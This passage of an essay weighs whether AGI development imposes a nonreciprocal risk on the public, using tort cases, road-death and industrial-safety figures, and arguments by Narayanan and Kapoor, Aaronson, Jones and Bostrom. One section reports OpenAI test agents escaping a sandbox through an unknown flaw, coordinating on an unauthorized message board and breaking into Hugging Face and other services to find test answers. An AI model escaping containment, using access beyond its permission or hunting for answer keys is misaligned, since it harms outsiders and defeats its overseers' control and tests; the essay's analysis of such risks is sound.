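Douglas and colleagues adopt the philosophers Maheshwari and Nyholm's account of when depending on someone else's decision becomes domination. The exposed person must depend on the decision-maker, there must be a difference in power between them, and the decision-maker's power must be arbitrary, so that the exposed person cannot limit or control it. In their example, a company testing self-driving taxis in a suburb dominates other road users, who can only campaign for a ban and have no control over how the taxis operate beyond what traffic law provides. The company does not dominate its passengers, because they chose to ride and it must answer to them.

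With AGI, most people are like the other road users. They depend on developers to keep dangerous systems under control and have no similar power in return. Whether the developers' power is arbitrary depends on the rules that bind them. Companies have adopted some rules themselves, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Häggström describes. It sorts models by how dangerous they are and limits what the company may do at each level. But OpenAI wrote the framework and revised it in 2025, so the public cannot rely on it as pedestrians rely on traffic law.

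Douglas and colleagues think developers can avoid domination by meeting their obligations to reduce risks and to answer for their decisions. This seems too generous, given the definition of arbitrary power they borrow from the political theorist Lovett. He asks whether outside rules restrict how someone could use their power. By that standard, a careful developer still dominates people if only its own good intentions keep it careful.

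One might object that this reasoning condemns too much. The online essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* (2023) argues that even an AGI that obeyed its makers perfectly would impose their values on billions of people who had no say. A commenter replied that industrialization also changed the world without everyone's agreement, and that stopping it might have left people worse off. The commenter preferred a society in which people may build and sell new technology as long as they obey the law. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody may transform society without permission. But it does not address the argument from extinction, because the commenter explicitly set aside the danger that developers lose control of AGI.

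### When AI agents broke into other companies' systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company outside the test that hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. Agents are AI systems that can take actions on a computer as well as produce text.

In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI says it was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off some of their safeguards. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software inside the sandbox, used it to get online and broke into Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), they had reasoned that the solutions to the test might be stored there. OpenAI described the attack as an unintended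 byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor for the AI safety group Redwood Research. Drawing on the investigation, TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *After Hugging Face was attacked by AI agents* reported that the agents took more than 17,000 actions, and Mint's *When AI learns to cheat* reported that 41 Hugging Face server workers were compromised.

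The intrusion lasted about four days. The agents copied three partial datasets containing answers to a different test from the one they were taking. Hugging Face contained the attack before OpenAI got in touch. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face acknowledged that the intruder had reached internal datasets and several credentials, but reported no sign of tampering with its public models. According to *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο*, on the Greek news site Newsbeast, its staff then spent long hours rebuilding about a third of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

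Besides Hugging Face, the agents gained access to four other services during the attack, Andreas Stegmüller reported in *OpenAI*, an article for the German site Hardwareluxx. OpenAI found that the agents had used publicly exposed credentials belonging to other third parties. The agents escaped through Artifactory, software that had already caused problems inside OpenAI. In May, agents used it in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage.

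The Hugging Face attack resembles *Rylands v. Fletcher*, with a sandbox in place of the reservoir and an unnoticed software flaw in place of the old mine shaft. Hugging Face was doing nothing comparable to OpenAI. Any carelessness about its own security would have endangered itself and its users. It is not a typical bystander, though, because it makes its money from AI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded to the attack by writing that it was time "to accelerate".

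The attack also supports Häggström's earlier point that safety testing can itself be dangerous, because a company has to run a model to test it. The model can therefore harm outsiders even if the company never releases it.

The incidents show that developers can lose control of their systems and that this can harm outsiders, but not that AGI would cause a catastrophe or how likely one is. The agents were looking for test answers, and there is no sign that they were trying to gain lasting control over anything. Newsbeast reported that they repeated steps they had already completed and lost track of what they were doing. Hugging Face's engineers stopped them, and money could cover most of the damage. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards in its public products would have recognized the behavior as unsafe. Concluding from these intrusions that AGI could cause human extinction still requires Häggström's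 premises about much more capable machines.

### The reply that developers would die too

AI developers and their families would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else, so it may seem unfair to say that they impose the risk on others.

The taxi driver would die in the crash along with his passengers, but they would hardly find his plan more acceptable for that reason. Fletcher's airplane example is clearer. A pilot who crashes into a house is at least as likely to die as the people inside, yet Fletcher treated the danger to people on the ground as a standard case of nonreciprocal risk. The family in the house creates no danger for the pilot, and the danger he creates for himself does not change that. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* similarly argues that being entitled to stake your own life on a bet that could make you a fortune does not entitle you to stake someone else's.

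The answer holds by definition, but shared exposure may still matter morally. Douglas and colleagues warn of moral hazard, in which people take more risks because others will bear the consequences. A factory owner who lives far from his factory's smoke has this problem. But a developer who would die in an AI catastrophe has a strong reason to prevent one, which benefits the people who depend on him.

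That reason protects them only in part, because the developer can gain much more from success than they can. Suppose that anyone who dies loses 100 units of well-being, and that successful AGI would give its developer 25 units and the farmer in Bolivia 1 unit. A person who gains *G* from success and loses *L* from disaster breaks even when the chance of disaster is *G* / (*G* + *L*). The developer would therefore accept any risk below 20 percent, while the farmer would refuse anything above about 1 percent. These figures are invented, but any two people who face the same loss and expect different gains will break even at different levels of risk.

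Competition weakens the protection further. Häggström suggests that one motive for AI companies is the belief that if they do not build the technology, someone else will. A developer who believes this does not expect stopping to make him any safer, so fear for his own life gives him little reason to stop. In smaller accidents, developers and outsiders are also much less equally exposed. OpenAI's agents attacked some of OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face, but the work of rebuilding Hugging Face fell to its own staff.

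The developer might add that everyone would also share in the benefits. In response, the 2023 essay gives the example of a stranger who drugs a short-sighted person in an alley and performs laser eye surgery on them. Even if the operation succeeds, the stranger has taken away the patient's choice. Hansson's criterion is less strict about choice and would allow the risk if the people exposed to it received a fair share of the advantages. That share would justify the one-sided risk but would not make it reciprocal.

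To show that the risk is reciprocal, a defender of the companies would have to show that ordinary people create some of it. People who pay for AI products might, since their money helps fund the next model, but the farmer in Bolivia may never have used an AI product.

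## The case that AGI is an ordinary risk of industrial life, like driving

The farmer in Bolivia also lives with trucks, power lines and pesticide factories that he never chose. He may benefit from them without owning any, because trucks take his crops to market and electricity keeps vaccines cold at the local clinic. People who regard AGI as an ordinary risk think he is in the same position with AI. They can admit that the companies endanger him and he does not endanger them, but they think this gives him no special complaint, because everybody in an industrial society puts up with other people's machines and is better off for it.

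### The boiler that landed next door

The classic statement of this argument is an 1873 New York decision, *Losee v. Buchanan*. A steam boiler used by the Saratoga Paper Company had exploded and landed on the property of a neighbor, Harvey Losee. A jury found the company negligent but cleared two other defendants, so Losee could recover from them only under strict liability, which Commissioner Earl refused to apply.

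"We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads", Earl wrote, because civilization rests on them. He held that if one of these accidentally damages a neighbor's property and nobody was careless, the neighbor is already compensated by his share in the general good and his right to put the same things on his own land. Similarly, anyone who travels on a public highway takes the risk of being injured in an accident that is nobody's fault, however badly it hurts him. Earl also refused to follow the English rule in *Rylands*, which he thought conflicted with settled American law.

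An equal right to install a boiler is different from reciprocity in Fletcher's sense, which compares the dangers that people actually impose. A man who owns no boiler imposes none. With AGI, the equal right is worth very little, because the farmer may be free to train a frontier model but will never have the money. The argument therefore has to rest on the general good. Earl simply assumed that Losee received enough of it, whereas Hansson would ask how large Losee's share was.

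Earl's rule had exceptions that matter for AI. He agreed that a canal company had to pay when its blasting threw rocks against a house, even if it blasted skillfully, because flying rocks were the necessary result of the work. He also agreed that the keeper of a fierce animal must pay for the harm it does, since the keeper knows its nature and can usually restrain it. A boiler explosion fitted neither exception, and Earl declined to extend the rules for live animals to inanimate property. AI agents are inanimate too, but they can act in ways their makers neither ordered nor wanted, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face. Frontier models resemble Earl's fierce animal more closely as such escapes become more frequent.

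### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, group AI with Earl's machines. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare it to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their view of the risks on the delay between an invention and its use. After researchers find a better method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to adopt them, and organizations have to rearrange their work. They believe most of AI's benefits and dangers arise when people deploy it, which gives companies and governments many chances to intervene. They think deployment is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed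 two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could expand their trials.

They also expect familiar remedies to work. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore the cost. They stopped when regulation made them bear it themselves. Among makers of self-driving cars, cautious Waymo pulled ahead of the more aggressive Cruise, partly because Cruise lost its license.

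Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by an AI acting against its makers' intentions a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to settle the matter. Similarly, astronomers in early 2025 gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would give much power to a machine that misreads its instructions. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important. An AI might instead behave well only until it had power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by testing models, examining their internals and keeping safeguards outside them.

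In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor denied that "normal" means harmless or predictable. They argued that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems and should stay there, so that a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They acknowledged that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

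Critics dispute several steps in this reasoning. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that people can control advanced AI without first giving it the right goals. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. A slow start is weak evidence about how a technology will behave once it is much more capable.

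In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but thought that AI's unforeseen abilities justified extraordinary government action. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption gives little protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganize a company before doing harm. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be in real danger, but they would strengthen the defenses of these places before restricting what AI companies may release. They argue that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it comes before any demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

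Häggström wants developers to show that the risk is small, while Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to show that a restriction is necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about responsibility is strongest when a criminal misuses someone else's model, and much weaker when a company's own system does the damage with no criminal involved, as happened at Hugging Face.

That attack began in a test inside OpenAI, so it also counts against the claim that AI's dangers arise mainly from deployment. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, nevertheless sees it as a familiar kind of corporate failure. She reports that OpenAI had spotted warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them, and she complains that talk of agent "civilizations" distracts from the people responsible. Her reading fits the view that AI is an ordinary industrial hazard, but it would not protect OpenAI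 from liability under Earl's rule, because he excused only defendants who had not been careless.

### How cars became ordinary

A dangerous activity can become ordinary if enough people take it up. In 1900 the United States had about 8,000 registered cars, so nearly everyone who met one on the road was a non-driver. In *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), a Georgia court declined to class cars with ferocious animals. By the end of the 1920s Americans had registered more than 20 million cars, and anyone a car might hit was quite likely to be a driver too. Fletcher relied on this overlap when he wrote, "If we all drive, we must suffer the costs of ordinary driving."

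AI is also becoming common. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, although most used it so rarely that it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. But each new driver puts another dangerous car on the road, while someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe does not make a frontier model harder to control. A chatbot user is more like an airline passenger, who helps pay for the flight but does not fly the plane. If everyone in a town under a flight path flew twice a year, they would benefit from aviation but still pose no danger to the pilots.

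American law might still count AI as common. According to the commentary in the *Restatement (Third)*, a company that carries electricity to most buildings in a community is engaged in a common activity, even if no other company does it, because its wires reach nearly everyone. A court could reason the same way about a chatbot that most households use. This would help AI companies avoid strict liability, but it would not make the risk reciprocal. The reasoning would also be weaker for people who have no connection to the service, like the farmer.

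If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about deployment, users have more in common with drivers. A hospital that relies on a faulty diagnostic tool endangers patients, and a firm that carelessly gives an agent access to its accounts endangers its customers. Millions of people and organizations could impose such risks on each other, much as drivers do. The danger that a developer loses control of a frontier model during training or testing is different, because users contribute to it only with their money. The driving analogy therefore fits everyday AI accidents better than the catastrophe that Häggström fears.

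### Who gets hurt on the roads

Driving is a less reciprocal risk than the analogy suggests. More than half of the people who die on the roads are walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). Pedestrians alone account for 23 percent of deaths in WHO's 2023 figures, as summarized in PAHO's *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue*. Pedestrians can make a driver swerve, but they seldom kill one. Speed widens this imbalance, because the driver saves time while the pedestrian faces greater danger. A pedestrian hit by the front of a car is 4.5 times as likely to die at 65 kilometers an hour as at 50, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026).

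Two drivers can also impose very unequal risks on each other, even if they are equally careful. When vehicles collide, each one's change in velocity is inversely proportional to its mass. If a 3,000-kilogram pickup hits a 1,000-kilogram car, the car's velocity changes three times as much as the pickup's, and a larger change is more likely to kill the people inside.

The imbalance is greatest in poor countries. According to WHO figures reported by the Argentine road safety group Luchemos por la Vida, low-income countries have 9 percent of the world's people and less than 1 percent of its motor vehicles, but 13 percent of its road deaths. High-income countries have 16 percent of the people, 28 percent of the vehicles and 8 percent of the deaths. Low-income countries therefore have at least 45 times as many deaths per vehicle. The risk is one-sided within poor countries, where the few people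 who have vehicles endanger the many who walk beside the same roads. Drivers in rich countries do not cause these deaths. Road deaths have fallen 36 percent in WHO's European Region and risen 17 percent in its African Region.

A defender of AGI development can use these figures to argue that one-sided danger alone is no reason to forbid AGI, since every country permits driving although much of its danger is one-sided. But the figures also make driving a weaker precedent for leaving victims to bear their own losses. Germany has held the keeper of a motor vehicle strictly liable for most injuries to others since 1909, even though driving became common there long ago. People can accept cars as part of ordinary life and still think a pedestrian deserves payment from the person whose car hit him.

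### One percent over a lifetime, or all at once

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker compares the risk from AGI to the risks of everyday life. People who drive to work may run somebody over, and people who talk to a friend may pass on the flu. Because everyone already endangers others, he thinks nobody can condemn AGI merely for creating a chance of death. He regards human extinction as "another risk among many" and would accept a substantial chance of it, since everyone now alive will otherwise die and he sees AGI as the only plausible escape.

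WHO counted 1.16 million road deaths in 2025. Among about 8 billion people, that is a risk of roughly 1.5 in 10,000 a year, or about 1 percent over 70 years. WHO's older estimate of 1.19 million deaths a year gives almost the same result. The average person thus has about the same chance of dying on the roads in a lifetime as Häggström's taxi passengers would have of dying in one jump.

If AGI development carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is 80 million. At the present rate, road accidents would kill 81 million people in 70 years. The two risks are about equal if we compare only total deaths or only each person's chance of dying.

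Even for one person, however, the two risks are not quite equal. Road deaths are spread over a lifetime, while an AI catastrophe might come soon. A newborn who would otherwise live for 70 years loses on average about 8 months of life to an immediate 1 percent risk of death. If the same risk were spread evenly over the 70 years, the average loss would be about 4 months.

The larger difference is that road deaths happen mostly independently of one another. If they were fully independent, chance alone would usually change the world's annual total by only a thousand or so. The toll is terrible but steady, and no year of crashes could come close to killing everyone. The AGI gamble would probably kill no one, but if it failed, it would kill everyone.

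Survivors can also learn from crashes. The road safety charity iRAP's *WHO new data* reports that total road deaths fell by 9 percent between 2011 and 2025 and deaths per person fell by 21 percent, even as the world added more than a billion vehicles. Engineers and governments achieved this by studying past accidents, which nobody could do after an accident that killed everyone.

People on the roads also have some control over their own risk. According to the WHO, a seat belt can halve a car occupant's risk of death, and a proper helmet can cut a motorcyclist's to less than a sixth. Towns can lower their speed limits. The farmer in Bolivia has no comparable way to reduce the risk from a training run in California.

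Decker would reply that it makes no difference to the dead how many others died with them. He believes that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. That trade would increase their expected years of life if the benefit were large enough. A person with 40 years left who expected AGI to double that would break even at a 50 percent chance of immediate death. If she expected only one extra year, she would break even at about 2.4 percent. The argument depends almost entirely on the size of the promised benefit, and Decker offers no evidence that AGI would give immortality to everyone whose life it put at risk.

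He also claims that opponents who reject one risk of death and accept another have conceded that only the numbers matter. Steigleder's theory shows this is wrong, because it distinguishes careful driving from a risk of mass death without adding up expected deaths.

### Bhopal and the limits set by a safety regulator

Industry has long caused disasters much larger than a car crash but far short of human extinction. On the night of December 2, 1984, a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal leaked about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous chemical, over the surrounding neighborhoods. The state government later attributed 3,787 deaths to the leak, though other estimates reach 15,000 or more. More than half a million people were injured. Many of the victims were poor families living beside the plant. They may have benefited from pesticides, which help to feed India, but it is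 hard to argue that this benefit had already compensated them for the harm.

Like Earl, India's Supreme Court accepted that a developing economy needs dangerous industries, but it drew the opposite lesson, that those industries should therefore carry the cost of accidents. In *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India*, a case about another gas leak a year after Bhopal, it held that a company running a hazardous plant must pay for any accident, without even the exceptions that *Rylands* allowed.

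Safety regulators have tried to set in advance how much danger an industry may impose. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says a worker's risk of death should not exceed 1 in 1,000 a year. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them for society's benefit. The regulator regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between that level and the limit, a company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

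The table compares these limits with the road figures and the assumed 1 percent chance of extinction. The figures for rich and poor countries are approximate because they come from applying the shares above to 2025 deaths.

| Risk or limit | Chance of death per person per year |
|---|---|
| British limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 percent chance of extinction, spread over 10 years | 1 in 1,000 |
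| Roads in low-income countries | 1 in 4,800 |
| Roads, world average | 1 in 6,900 |
| 1 percent chance of extinction, spread over 70 years | 1 in 7,000 |
| British limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Roads in high-income countries | 1 in 14,000 |
| Broadly acceptable in Britain | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A 1 percent chance of extinction would exceed the British limit on risk to the public even if it were spread over a lifetime. The risk of dying on the world's roads would exceed it too. This gives some support to people who call AGI an ordinary risk, because humanity already tolerates a danger of that size. It is less clear that humanity should, and the safer roads of rich countries show that it doesn't have to.

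The British regulator has a separate limit for societal risk, its term for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site intolerable if the chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The regulator plainly did not have human extinction in mind. Taken literally, the limit would allow a 1 percent chance of extinction spread over 70 years, or about 1 in 7,000 a year, although extinction would kill 160 million times as many people as an accident with 50 deaths.

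Safety engineers commonly extend such a limit by lowering the permitted chance in proportion to the number of deaths. A 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people is an expected loss of 0.01 lives a year. For an accident that kills 8 billion people, the same expected loss allows a chance of only 1 in 800 billion a year. A defender of AGI could fairly object that this limit was designed for one chemical plant, while AGI might benefit the whole world. But even a limit a million times looser would allow only 1 in 800,000 a year. A 1 percent chance over 70 years is about 1 in 7,000 a year, which is more than 100 times higher.

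The defender's better reply is that the real chance is far below 1 percent. British operators of the most hazardous chemical sites must make such a case to the regulator before they start work, and they can draw on decades of records of leaks, fires and failed valves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can do the same for AI, because there is no set of similar past events and no precise model from which to calculate the odds. They conclude that governments should not base policy on such estimates and should prepare society to absorb harm and recover from it. That advice is sensible for cyberattacks and faulty medical software, but it helps with an accident that nobody survives only if the preparations prevent the accident.

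## The case that reciprocity is the wrong test

People who compare AGI to driving and people who compare it to overflights disagree about who endangers whom, but both think the question matters. Other critics think it doesn't. Some find Fletcher's test unfair or confused, and others would instead calculate whether people can expect longer and better lives with AGI than without it.

### Avoiding the risk and sharing the benefits

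In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* (2014), the legal philosopher Adam Slavny looks for a moral reason to make people pay for nonreciprocal risks. He considers fairness, causation and standing (roughly, whether the victim is in a position to complain) but finds no compelling reason in any of them. He argues that two other considerations override nonreciprocity: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity.

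Imagine two neighbors whose barns stand side by side. One burns strips of dry grass every spring, which protects both properties from wildfires. The other sets off fireworks for fun. If each is equally likely to burn down the other's barn, Fletcher's test treats the risks as reciprocal and leaves any loss with whoever suffers it. But the second neighbor could easily have skipped the fireworks, and only he benefited from them, so it seems fair to make him pay if a rocket burns the other's barn.

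Fletcher can answer part of this. Whether he excuses someone for creating a risk already depends on whether they could have acted differently. He deliberately ignored benefits because judges had used the gains of streetcar passengers to justify denying injured people compensation. That is a good reason to ignore benefits to other people, but not benefits to the victim. The law professor Gregory Keating, who counts Fletcher as a forerunner, does consider benefits. According to *Rawls in Tort Theory* (Zipursky, 2004), Keating would make a business pay for the accidents typical of its work even if it took care, so that everyone who gains from the risk shares the cost.

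Slavny's considerations and Fletcher's test give the same result for the farmer in Bolivia. He cannot avoid the risk from AGI and may gain little from the technology, while the developers expect to gain a great deal and could stop. The results differ for a cancer patient whose only hope of survival is a drug that AGI might discover. She poses no danger to the developers, so the risk to her is one-sided, but by Slavny's standard her complaint is weaker than the farmer's.

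### Paying for a risk that hurts nobody

Heidi Hurd, a law professor and friend of Fletcher's, calls his article her favorite piece of legal scholarship, but in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (2003) she calls its thesis "ultimately conceptually incoherent".

Hurd first asks what the person who creates a one-sided risk has done wrong. The shipowner in *Vincent* saved his ship by damaging the dock, so he gained from the harm itself. An airline gains nothing when its plane crashes into a house. If it has taken an unfair advantage of the family inside, it did so earlier, by flying over people who posed no danger to it. Hurd concludes that, under Fletcher's theory, people should have to pay for imposing a risk, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A man who keeps an ocelot, a kind of wildcat, would owe his neighbors money from the day he brought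 it home. Under tort law they get nothing until the ocelot bites someone, so Hurd thinks the theory fails to explain the law it was meant to explain. She also thinks the theory cannot allow excuses, since a person who takes your umbrella by mistake must still give it back.

A defender of Fletcher could reply that paying for harm and paying for risk cost the same on average. If an activity has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $1 million of damage, its owner can expect to pay $1,000 a year either way. If payment is due only after an accident, courts don't have to price every risk, and the money goes to the person who needs it. Keating's theory also supports focusing on the injury, because chance decides which of the people at risk gets hurt, and it is unfair to leave the whole loss with that person. As Zipursky explains it, other people's savings do not make up for what the victim has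 lost.

This reply fails for human extinction, because only a charge collected in advance could work. A tax on risk, which Hurd presents as an embarrassing consequence of Fletcher's theory, suits developing AGI better than it suits keeping ocelots.

Hurd's deeper objection is that risk alone wrongs nobody. If a safe hangs over a sidewalk but never falls, a pedestrian who walks under it and never finds out is no worse off. Whoever hung the safe may deserve punishment for recklessness, but she thinks the pedestrian has no claim against that person. Steigleder would disagree, since he thinks Smith wronged Jones even though the pistol was empty.

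If Hurd is right, the farmer in Bolivia has no claim of his own against AI developers unless something goes wrong or he learns of the danger and is afraid, since she counts fear as a harm. A government could still make reckless AI development a crime, as reckless driving is even when it hurts nobody. Hurd's objection could therefore lead to stricter control than Fletcher's theory, which lets a useful activity continue as long as someone pays.

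### Comparing unlike dangers

Hurd points out that a court applying Fletcher's test would have to add up everything that each person does to endanger the other. For example, a pit bull's owner seems to impose a one-sided risk on a neighbor whose only pets are goldfish, but the neighbor may also own a tractor that could roll downhill, a pond that could flood and a boomerang that a child might throw.

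Hurd thinks the court could not sort these dangers into kinds. Ocelots pounce from high places, so an ocelot and a hanging safe both create "risks from above", as do golfers and people who keep pigeons. If the category is objects flying through the air, it includes both a hired killer with a machine gun and a seven-year-old throwing a frisbee. Fletcher noticed this difficulty himself, and Hurd is puzzled that he did not abandon the theory.

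The best defense is to compare how likely each danger is to kill or injure someone, and how severe the injury would be, regardless of the mechanism. Fletcher's principle of equal security supports this measure, because people care more about whether they will die than about what will kill them. By this measure, the killer and the child differ so much that nobody needs a precise scale. The same is true of AGI developers and the farmer if Häggström is right about the danger.

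It is harder to say whose estimate of the danger a court should use. If the laws of physics fix every event in advance, a bullet that missed was never going to hit. Hurd infers that a risk is only a measure of what somebody doesn't know. Judging both people by what one of them knew seems unfair to the other. But judging them by what an ideal observer would know may condemn someone for a danger he could not have seen.

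Negligence law has a similar problem, because a judge who weighs the burden of a precaution against the chance of an accident needs an estimate of that chance. The judge can use accident records for cars, but there are none for AGI, and estimates of its risk are far apart. Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk from an AI that escapes control may be zero, while Häggström puts the current risk of extinction well into double-digit percentages. Steigleder's rule of judging people by what they could reasonably have known excludes some estimates but does not determine which of these two to use.

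### Whom to include in the comparison

Fletcher's answer also depends on whether the community of risk is the few companies building AGI or everyone alive. A critic may suspect that people choose the community that gives the answer they want.

In Hurd's examples of bad driving, nearly everyone speeds on California freeways or uses a phone at the wheel. Because the risks among drivers are equal, Fletcher's test leaves each driver to bear his own losses, even though all of them would be safer if they all stopped. Under the same test, if every AI company cuts the same corners to keep up with the others, none of them owes the others compensation.

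Fletcher's defender can reply that the test compares the two parties to an accident. Just as a speeding driver who owes nothing to another speeder still owes something to the pedestrian he hits, a reckless AI company still owes something to people outside the industry. Asking whether AGI development is reciprocal therefore makes little sense without saying toward whom. Since Fletcher gives every individual in society a right to equal security, there is no good reason to leave out anyone in danger. But this defense does not establish how careful the companies should be with one another, so someone who wants to stop a race between them needs a different principle.

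### A fair rule that leaves everyone worse off

Many economists of law reject the comparison between injurer and victim. When a car hits a pedestrian, they see two people whose activities interfered with each other. In their view, making the driver pay only moves the loss from one to the other. Geistfeld (2003), in *Economic Analysis in a Unified Conception of Tort Law*, quotes the economist Ronald Coase, who called such problems "reciprocal" because preventing harm to one party imposes a cost on the other. In Coase's sense, every accident is reciprocal, even a plane crashing into a house. These economists would choose the legal rule that minimizes the total cost of injuries, precautions and lawsuits.

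Geistfeld describes a proof by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell that a "fair" tort rule can make everyone worse off than the rule that maximizes welfare. Suppose that all the residents of a town drive equally often. Strict liability costs each of them $500 a year in accidents, insurance and legal fees, while negligence costs each of them $400. Choosing strict liability because it seems fairer would make every resident $100 a year poorer.

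Fletcher could accept this example, since he saw no point in strict liability among people who endanger each other equally. The argument is much weaker for one-sided risks. If a cheaper rule saves a blaster $1,000 and costs his neighbors $500, the town as a whole is richer but the neighbors are poorer. They have no reason to prefer the cheaper rule unless he shares the savings. Economists often leave this sharing to the tax system, but Geistfeld argues that tort law can do it at lower cost. He also argues that a rule based on individual rights need not make everyone worse off, because Kaplow and Shavell's proof to the contrary depends on how they define fairness.

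### Aaronson's two percent

With AGI, the welfare calculation includes the possible end of humanity. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, proposed the "Faust parameter". He defined it as the highest chance of existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2 percent.

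Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the actual danger, which he gave separately in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. There he put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 percent, and thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. Even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century far above 2 percent, because of dangers such as nuclear war and climate change. He therefore favored continuing AI research with "extreme caution".

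Häggström treats the Faust parameter more broadly, as the level of extinction risk below which a person would let AI development continue. He warns against applying it to each new model separately. If Sam Altman may take a 2 percent risk with GPT-5, he may presumably take it again with GPT-6, and other companies may take it with their own models. The chance of surviving *n* releases is then 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, or 50.3 percent after 34 releases and 49.3 percent after 35. For the total risk of 35 releases to stay at 2 percent, the risk of each could be only about 1 in 1,700.

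This calculation assumes that each release carries a new and independent risk. If one unknown fact determined whether all such models were deadly, surviving the first would be good evidence that the others were safe. But later models are more capable, so surviving GPT-5 is little evidence that a much stronger successor would be safe. The objection applies to a company that reuses Aaronson's 2 percent for every product, but not to Aaronson, who offered to accept that risk once, in exchange for all the answers.

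### Jones's gamble on growth

The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people would accept in exchange for faster growth. In the simple version of *The AI Dilemma* (2024), AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone each year it is used. According to a summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, people in the model would run AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become about 50 times richer. The chance of surviving all 40 years is 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 0.67.

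This result assumes logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so becoming 50 times richer adds almost six times as much as one doubling. Jones (2025) also tries a standard formula with a risk aversion of 2, under which each doubling adds less than the one before, and unlimited wealth adds only twice as much well-being as the first doubling. Jones reports that the acceptable risk then drops to around 2 percent. In this version, people remain cautious even if growth becomes explosive, because no amount of money can make up for a substantial chance of death.

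The acceptable level of risk in Jones's model therefore depends on its assumptions. In the model, a promise of wealth alone is a poor reason to risk extinction unless people value becoming very rich almost as much as staying alive. The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also reduces death rates.

### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could let most of them live longer by curing the diseases and aging that kill them.

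He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. A risk *x* of immediate extinction then increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below about 33 percent.

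Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, so some of his models give less weight to years added to an already long life. Under his usual adjustment, a life 35 times as long is about 14 times as good, which lowers the 97 percent limit only to about 93 percent.

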